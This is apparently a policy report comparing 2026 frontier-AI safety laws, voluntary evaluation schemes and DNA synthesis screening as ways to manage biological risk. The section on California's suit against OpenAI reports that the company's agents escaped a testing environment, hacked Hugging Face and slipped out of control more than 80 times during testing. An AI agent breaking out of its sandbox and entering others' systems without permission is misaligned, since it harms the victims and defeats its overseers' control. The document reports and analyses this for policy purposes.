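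The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk as SB 53 does. It also requires a similar framework, and similar summaries when a developer releases a model. Some of the wording is stricter. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. A developer that wrote one vague paragraph about biological thresholds would have a weaker case in New York that it had complied.

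The deadline for reporting incidents is also much shorter. Developers have 72 hours after they determine that an incident has happened, or know enough to reasonably believe it has. They report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will publish annual reports from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law.

The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Like California, New York requires developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but doesn't require developers to use them.

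### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois copied most of the same structure in SB 315, but it is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its definitions of a large developer and of catastrophic biological risk match California's, while its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million match New York's.

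Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the state can charge a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing. The framework becomes compulsory on 1 January 2028. The annual audits begin on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later.

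The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site without taking notes. The audit report must describe the methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

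The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law, and doesn't have to test the model. In practice, an auditor would check whether the developer did what it committed to in its framework on biological risk. If the developer committed to an uplift study before releasing any model above a threshold, the auditor could ask for the study. If it committed only to a multiple-choice test that every current model passes, running that test might be enough.

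The competence rules require an auditor to have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. They do not require a biologist on the audit team, and a team without one might confirm that a test took place but miss that its questions were useless.

The developer also makes the redactions, and can remove whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The section on access gives state officials the report "with redactions" as well, although another section assumes they may obtain unredacted copies. If officials normally see only the redacted version, a developer could hide a biological detail from the people best placed to act on it.

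The whistleblower rules in Illinois and in California's SB 53 both include an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites these features as an advance on California's rules. The firm is right that Illinois goes further on audits, which is where the state differs most from the other two.

### California's rules for auditors

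On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the people who audit AI companies. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations" with credentials from the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

California's new AI laws don't require developers to get an audit. They regulate who may carry one out, and under one of them an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability if its AI causes harm. A developer that isn't worried about liability can therefore continue to assess itself, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

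From 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. The independence rules are stricter than those in most of the arrangements under which outsiders now test models for biological risk.

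But many of those outside evaluators may not have to follow these rules. The rules cover audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a company has followed its SB 53 framework seems to qualify. Testing how well a model answers questions about viruses seems to be a different service, so a group like SecureBio might be able to continue without registering.

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some deadlines in the two laws by about a year. In the order, he also asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. The order did not create any compulsory checks, though such placements could eventually lead to them.

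### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. It issued an executive order with that aim shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it can't repeal them.

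In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might use its own authority to preempt state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 others objected in a joint letter, announced in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General, 2025).

The state laws do not appear to have lost their force. New York's code still lists the RAISE Act as taking effect in January, and California was adding to its rules in September 2026. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that on 30 September Newsom was still complaining about "the absence of federal leadership" and the lack of comprehensive federal rules.

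California, New York and Illinois all let officials designate a federal standard that companies can follow instead of some or all of the state rules. California and New York mainly require that standard to include equivalent incident reporting. Illinois also requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to its own, so a federal scheme based only on disclosure wouldn't qualify there. That condition would no longer matter if Congress expressly preempted state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

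### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent enforcement action so far concerns cybersecurity. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July incident in which its agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

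*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes two claims that rest on older and more general laws than SB 53, although SB 53 was already in force in July. The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means that it affects a community or a considerable number of people.

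A prosecutor might prefer those laws. The attack apparently didn't kill or injure anyone, so most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident wouldn't apply. The part about models that deceive their developers might apply, but the state would have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The older laws don't require any of this, and they allow a wider range of remedies than SB 53's penalties section, which provides only for fines.

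Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports.

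The state is also seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these cases as one violation each by both of the named OpenAI entities, the penalties would be at most $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably affect the company more than the fines.

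OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. Attorneys general from several states have separately demanded more openness from the company about the same incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

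The suit doesn't concern biological risk, but a developer might face a similar claim if it told customers its biological filters were effective while its own tests showed otherwise, even if nobody had used the model to make a weapon. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which would give the state a second basis for a claim. For now, enforcement is largely up to public officials. Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits over violations of their frontier AI laws, and California reserves its civil penalties for the attorney general, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

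### Which laws require biological testing

Of these regimes, only the EU's comes close to specifically requiring biological tests. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models for systemic risks, and signatories to the Code must always include biological risk. A developer that hasn't signed could propose another method, but it would still have to convince the Commission that it had dealt with the risk. The three American laws require a developer to publish and follow a policy on catastrophic risks, including biological ones, but let the developer choose its tests in that policy.

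Suppose a large developer releases its most capable model so far without letting any outside biologist test it. If it has signed the Code, it has probably broken its commitments, unless it searched properly for an evaluator and found none. California and New York allow this as long as the developer's framework didn't promise an outside test and the developer discloses that there wasn't one. In Illinois, an auditor would later check the framework for such a promise. Under the voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States, the developer could decline to have the model tested.

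The table compares these laws with the voluntary arrangements. "Own policy" means that the developer is bound only by what its safety framework promises.

| Regime | Publish | Report to an authority | Outside check | Withhold an unsafe model | Biological tests | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for Code signatories | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Full model report by release; serious incidents | Independent tests, with two exceptions; Commission can also test | Yes, under the developer's criteria; Commission can order withdrawal | Required | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
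| California SB 53 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Incidents within 15 days; risks from internal use | None required | Own policy | Own policy | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Incidents within 72 hours; risks from internal use | None required | Own policy | Own policy | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 2027 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Incidents within 72 hours; risks from internal use | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 | Own policy | Own policy | $1 million, then $3 million |
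| CAISSI agreements | No duty | Government sees its own test results | Tests by consent | No duty | By agreement | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | No duty | Early access by consent | Cyber benchmark only | No duty | None | None |
| White House Accord | No duty | No duty | Auditor of the company's choice checks its controls | No duty | None specified; pledge to monitor biosecurity | None |
| UK AISI agreements | No duty | Government sees its own test results | Tests by consent | No duty | By agreement | None |

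## Whether voluntary schemes are enough

In Britain and the United States, a developer can still release a frontier model without letting anyone outside the company test it for biological risk. Defenders of voluntary schemes see little harm in this, because the leading developers submit their models anyway and know better than officials how to test them. Critics expect developers to stop cooperating when a test result would cost them a lot of money.

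### The case for voluntary schemes

The Trump administration favoured a voluntary approach in its June order, which rules out using the new review scheme to create a mandatory licence. The Cato Institute called the White House Accord an innovative solution. Others accept only parts of the case for voluntary schemes.

One argument for voluntary schemes is that developers hold information governments lack, including the training data, versions of the model without safeguards, and records of what users ask. Officials who wrote rules without this information could easily miss the real dangers or forbid harmless work. According to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, made the related argument that researchers need to understand what models trained on biological data can do before anyone regulates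 them.

A government that lacks information can pass a law requiring developers to hand it over, as the EU has done. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer chooses what to reveal, and it has the least reason to reveal its worst results. Defenders of voluntary schemes can reply that a company may stop looking for bad results if finding one creates a legal duty. This is a serious problem, but voluntary rules can cause it too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's old safety framework gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A law could reduce the problem by requiring developers to run the tests as well as to act on the results.

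Defenders also argue that biological tests change too fast to be written into law. If a legislature had put the original Virology Capabilities Test in a statute, it would now be stuck with a test that most leading models pass. Anthropic's framework is easier to change. The company replaced it in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July.

But a company that can strengthen its rules in a month can weaken them just as quickly. Voluntary rules also don't always keep up with the science. The DNA industry's voluntary screening protocol changed only once between its first publication and 2019, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*.

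The last premise is that developers already have enough reason to take part and to act on what evaluators find. A company known to have helped a bioterrorist would lose customers and staff, and would probably face much harsher regulation. There is good evidence that these incentives work up to a point. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 95% of frontier language models had safeguards, and that assessing their biological risks before release had become standard practice. Developers adopted most of these measures before any law required them.

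These incentives are strongest for famous companies and for precautions that take little time or money. They are weaker when acting on a finding would mean losing months to a rival. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators step in, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Companies could agree to slow down together, but each would need to know that the others were complying, and most of the evidence would be inside the other companies.

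### The case for compulsion

In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) argued that voluntary commitments are important but "cannot stand alone". They noted that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary agreements to protect people in medical experiments or to keep live Ebola virus safe. Their proposal concerned advanced biological models, but much of their reasoning also applies to frontier models.

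A developer would bear only a small part of the harm if its model helped cause a pandemic. Suppose that delaying a release would cost a company $200 million, and that releasing the model now adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic costing the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion, five times the cost of the delay. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. If it considered only its finances, it would release the model. The figures are invented, but the company's expected loss will be smaller than the public's whenever a disaster could cost far more than the company is worth.

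Executives care about more than money and would not want to cause a pandemic. Delay also harms people outside the company, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model could have helped to develop. Officials may underestimate this harm, because the public will blame them for a disaster but probably not for a cure that arrives late. This is a good argument against a slow or broad approval system, but a weaker one against a short test of the few most capable models. Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to review models quickly, "with a presumption toward openness".

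Another argument for mandatory rules is that one company outside a voluntary scheme can undermine the safeguards of the rest. An attacker needs only one model, so excellent safeguards at nine companies achieve little if a tenth offers an equally capable model without any. Competition makes this worse, because the tenth company saves the money and time that the others spend on safety.

A national law would have the same weakness if the tenth company were abroad. In 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues still thought the United States was a promising place to start. Of 59 publications on biological models, 58% had an American author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. In Epoch AI's newer database, China and the United States are both dominant producers, so American rules alone would now leave out a large part of the field. A big market can still influence foreign companies.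 Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign DNA suppliers might adopt American screening rules to keep their American customers. The same incentive should influence companies that sell access to AI models, but it would hardly affect one that gives its weights away.

Supporters of mandatory evaluation also say a law need not specify the tests. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress let a federal agency have certain models evaluated before release and impose safety measures. Officials and outside experts would keep updating the tests. They would set thresholds in advance and could use harmless substitutes for dangerous work. For instance, they might test whether an AI-controlled robot can make a benign virus by itself, and base the threshold on how many steps it automates.

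This largely answers the worry about outdated statutes, but it makes the system depend on the agency. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over its regulator, among the risks of compulsory DNA screening. An AI regulator would be particularly vulnerable to capture, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies. The agency would also need far more money than the US government's AI testing centre has now.

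Raj Panjabi, who led biosecurity work in the Biden White House, doesn't think voluntary disclosure is adequate either. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), he objects that the White House Accord largely lets companies decide what their safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on. He wants independent evaluators to test models before release, though he doesn't say who should compel a developer that refuses.

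### What safety frameworks promise

A voluntary promise is useful to outsiders only if they can tell when a company has broken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what 12 companies promised in their safety frameworks. The researchers, all from SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

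Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
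| Governance, such as audits and oversight by the board | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the standard comes from earlier work led by one of the same researchers. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss. A company that adopted every commitment already made by at least one company would score three times the median, and companies can't easily claim that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made it.

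The study measures what companies promise in writing, not what they do, and a company may be more careful than its framework requires. But the wording makes it hard to hold companies to their promises. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that promises only that it "may consider" delaying a model that helps novices make a weapon can release the model without breaking that promise. A company could therefore have a clean record because it promised very little.

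Most of the companies also lack people whose job is to object. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive in charge of risk. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. This could gradually weaken everyone's standards, since each company could cite the others' behaviour as a reason to do less.

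### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, the company with the highest score, dropped its best-known promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions implied that it would pause training and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

Anthropic's main stated reason was that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive, speaking to TIME, questioned unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

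Williams and Freund point out that the pledge had never been absolute. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless believed the pledge was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

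Anthropic changed the promise before it had to keep it, so this is not quite a broken commitment. It also kept its existing biological safeguards. The company still promises, regardless of what competitors do, to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make known weapons. For models that could help expert teams make new ones, it will apply those protections to a wider range of uses. But Anthropic no longer promises to provide, alone, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights, and now recommends that level of security for the whole industry. This is a significant loss for biosecurity because the expert threat model includes state weapons programmes.

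Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a pledge it wouldn't honour. They also like the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it went ahead with a model, though the company still largely assesses itself.

That seems a fair judgement of Anthropic, but it weakens the case for voluntary schemes. The company with the strongest written commitments concluded that it couldn't keep the most demanding one alone. Anthropic more or less agrees, arguing in the same policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. This could be national regulation or, in the shorter run, a voluntary system run by auditors and standards bodies. Williams and Freund reply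 that a company that believes this should campaign harder for stronger rules.

### The comparison with DNA synthesis

Biosecurity specialists have much longer experience with voluntary rules in the market for synthetic DNA, where companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. A careful supplier compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening gives the supplier a chance to stop an attacker before the DNA is shipped, whichever AI model the attacker used.

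Hopkins recounts that in 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't adequately vetted the purchase. Several of the largest suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US government issued guidance in 2010 but didn't make it binding.

The consortium's members took on costs that no law required, which is a success for the voluntary approach. But nobody could make other suppliers do the same, and the government didn't update its guidance until 2023. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* describes notable gaps in the guidelines and standards, which led suppliers to apply them unevenly.

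In 2024 three researchers tested the system by placing disguised orders for DNA connected with a dangerous virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that 36 of the 38 companies tested were willing to supply the DNA, including 12 members of the consortium. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders came from people linked to prominent laboratories at MIT, and argued that its members had screened both the orders and the customer correctly. The objection is reasonable, and the test doesn't establish that a stranger would have received the same DNA. But it does suggest that a respected affiliation can outweigh a suspicious order, and AI developers' trusted access programmes could have the same problem.

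The voluntary system did better when researchers found a flaw in the screening software itself. In computer-based tests, the software missed some AI-redesigned protein sequences. The software's makers released fixes before the study appeared in October 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. They wanted to fix the flaw and could do so cheaply. Uneven coverage is harder to solve, because a supplier that skips screening saves money.

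#### American rules in late 2026

The US government first used its research budget to widen the system. Under a 2024 framework, recipients of federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

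The new policy is much stricter, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, with a program that NIST has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the suppliers itself, whereas the old system relied on their assurances. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which will have to block any job that a verified program hasn't approved. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

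But the policy binds only people and organisations that take federal research money. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill in January that would direct the commerce secretary to require screening by gene synthesis providers. As of October, the bill had not advanced, according to Panjabi. A similar bill is before the House.

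In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to support the law, because it would impose the same costs on their competitors. AI developers that pay for extensive biological testing could make the same argument for requiring it across their own industry.

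#### Where the comparison breaks down

Wide coverage can hinder an attacker even if some suppliers never screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want it to stay unclear which suppliers might let a dangerous order through, since an attacker who knew could avoid the ones that screen. An attacker who chose at random would have at most a one in five chance of reaching a supplier that doesn't screen, and might be reported to the police after guessing wrong.

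AI developers can't rely on the same uncertainty. Anyone can test whether a model answers dangerous questions, and can download an open-weight model to do so in private. If four-fifths of AI developers had good safeguards, attackers could quickly find the rest at little risk. Partial coverage therefore protects the public less in AI than in DNA synthesis, which strengthens the case for compulsory schemes.

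The comparison is less helpful on standards. DNA suppliers can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, and NIST can check whether screening software finds those sequences. Nobody has an equally clear measure of how much a model helps an attacker. If a law required AI developers to pass a biological test, it would be much less certain what counts as passing.

### Three hard cases

#### An open-weight developer that never submits

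Under a voluntary scheme, a company can train a highly capable model and publish the weights without letting any outside evaluator see it first. The only response the scheme allows is criticism. Evaluators can test the model afterwards, but the weights cannot be recalled once they are public.

A compulsory test before release would work if the company did business where the law applied. Officials would also need the power to stop the release, since publishing a bad result alongside the weights would mainly help attackers choose which model to download. The American state laws don't give officials that power. Most of the duties in those laws also apply only to companies with large revenues, so a well-funded start-up could escape them.

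If the company is abroad and sells nothing in the country, a national law probably won't reach it either. An international agreement would help but could take years. In the meantime, governments can do more about the later steps of an attack. Compulsory DNA screening would make the advice from a company's model harder to use, even if the company itself is unregulated. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a malicious expert might still make dangerous material undetected, so they want governments to review the models as well as screen DNA orders.

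#### A bad finding days before launch

An evaluator might discover, four days before a model's release, that a certain kind of request gets past the safeguards and produces useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. If the developer can fix the filter over the weekend, it almost certainly will. But a voluntary scheme may not be enough to delay the release if the fix would take two months and a rival plans to launch next week.

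Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether to delay a release when an evaluation finds a risk. It would be under pressure to conclude that the finding was exaggerated, or that its model added little to the danger from models already on sale. A firm rule in its safety framework would help the staff who wanted to wait. But Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would now pause even if it couldn't meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

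Existing laws don't fully settle whether voluntary schemes are enough, because the EU's Code and California law both hold developers largely to rules they wrote themselves. An agency with the power Bloomfield and colleagues propose could order a delay. It might also order one because of an evaluator's mistake, since an evaluator with a few days' access has little time to check a surprising result. Developers would then have a strong reason to give evaluators less access.

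Panjabi's experience suggests a way to reduce both dangers. In 2023 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi recommended waiting. Officials had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and they had no evidence of it. Panjabi wants governments to agree on similar triggers for AI, each paired with an action.

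One of his triggers for independent testing before release is evidence that somebody without advanced expertise has used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgement. But evaluators would have to be testing already to find much of this evidence, and the trigger is too general to help a developer with four days left. A more precise rule might be that if evaluators get dangerous help in more than 1% of attempts on an agreed subject, the developer delays the launch until a second team has tried and failed to repeat the result. A company could adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a law could require one, but it would have to be set before anyone knew which model it would delay.

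#### A university releasing a biological model

In a survey commissioned by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Epoch AI found 1,196 AI models relevant to biology released since September 2024. Universities had made most of those whose origin it could trace. A university team might, for example, train a model on viral genomes to help improve vaccines, and plan to publish its weights with the paper.

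Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguards, and more than half of those were frontier language models. Among the remaining biological models, 1.4%, or roughly 17, had documented safeguards. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment. An earlier Epoch AI survey, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, so there is no sign of rapid improvement.

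Many of the 97% of models without reported safeguards may not need them, because they predict the properties of small drug molecules or do other work with little obvious relevance to a pandemic. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the data from papers, and although it checked every reported safeguard by hand, it could have missed others. Still, few academic developers have adopted the practices that frontier companies now treat as routine.

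These scientists have voluntary commitments too. Signatories of the 2024 statement Responsible AI x Biodesign agreed to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that self-assessment will be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, often know little about biosecurity and have no standard method to follow.

Safeguards on open-weight models also don't last long. The creators of Evo, a model that predicts and designs DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Within weeks of its release, other scientists had trained it further on a harmless family of viruses that infect humans. Testing only the original model may therefore not be enough. People may also need less expertise to use such a model than its creators expect. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general-purpose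 AI could help people operate biological tools, and perhaps replicate restricted ones or get around their safeguards.

A compulsory scheme for universities would have to be carefully targeted. If officials spent 20 working days on each of the 1,196 models, they would need almost 24,000 in total. Bloomfield and colleagues would cover only models trained with very large amounts of both computing power and biological data, or with less computing power but especially sensitive data. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the first group. But the largest training runs of specialised models for which Epoch AI has estimates used only about 10²⁴, so none of those models would reach the threshold. Nearly all the models covered would therefore fall under the rule on sensitive data, such as records linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread. That may be the better rule anyway, since Epoch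 AI thinks progress in these models depends more on data than on computing power.

Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is strongest for these models, because evaluators have less experience with them than with chatbots. It supports a narrow rule more than it supports waiting. Officials could require an assessment when a team uses the most sensitive data, then use the results to decide whether to restrict anything.

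The US government already has some influence over universities. A policy issued in July 2026 holds researchers, institutions and funders responsible for evaluating and reporting high-risk life science research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the policy isn't meant to impede researchers' ability to publish. Releasing a model is a form of publication, so officials would probably need a specific rule to cover it.

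### Mixed designs

Most practical proposals combine voluntary and compulsory parts. Usually, companies develop a standard voluntarily and legislators later write it into law, as happened with safety frameworks. This sequence lets companies find out what is workable before the law requires it, and the law then applies to companies that would never have volunteered.

Basing a law on a voluntary standard works badly if legislators adopt the standard's form but leave its content to the companies. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to write a vaguer one. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a minimum set of commitments. The practices behind the 54% peer ceiling would be good candidates, because at least one company has already accepted each of them.

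A law could also make testing compulsory while an agency keeps the test up to date. NTI wants Congress to do this for DNA synthesis screening. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, while NIST tested the screening programs. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes that the Senate bill would check suppliers through audits and adversarial tests. An equivalent law for frontier models could require an outside biological evaluation, set a minimum period of access and let the agency approve evaluators and methods. That would address developers that refuse to submit and assessments that last only four days. The agency would still need officials who understood the tests and funding that continued after an election.

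Governments can also attach conditions to the money they spend. Hopkins recommends using federal procurement rules to spread DNA screening. Officials could similarly decline to buy AI services from developers that hadn't submitted their models for evaluation, or require universities to assess risky biological models as a condition of a grant. Often they wouldn't have to wait for Congress. But the new DNA policy can't bind a private company that doesn't want government money, and conditions on AI spending would have the same limit.

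Companies could make conditional promises where no law exists. Anthropic has committed to following some of its stricter recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If every leading company made a matching promise, none would have to accept a delay alone. Each would need reliable evidence that the others were complying, which outside evaluators could supply if they had enough access and were free to report violations. Such promises could restrain the companies that made them, but a developer that never joined could still release its model, which might give the others a reason to abandon their promises.
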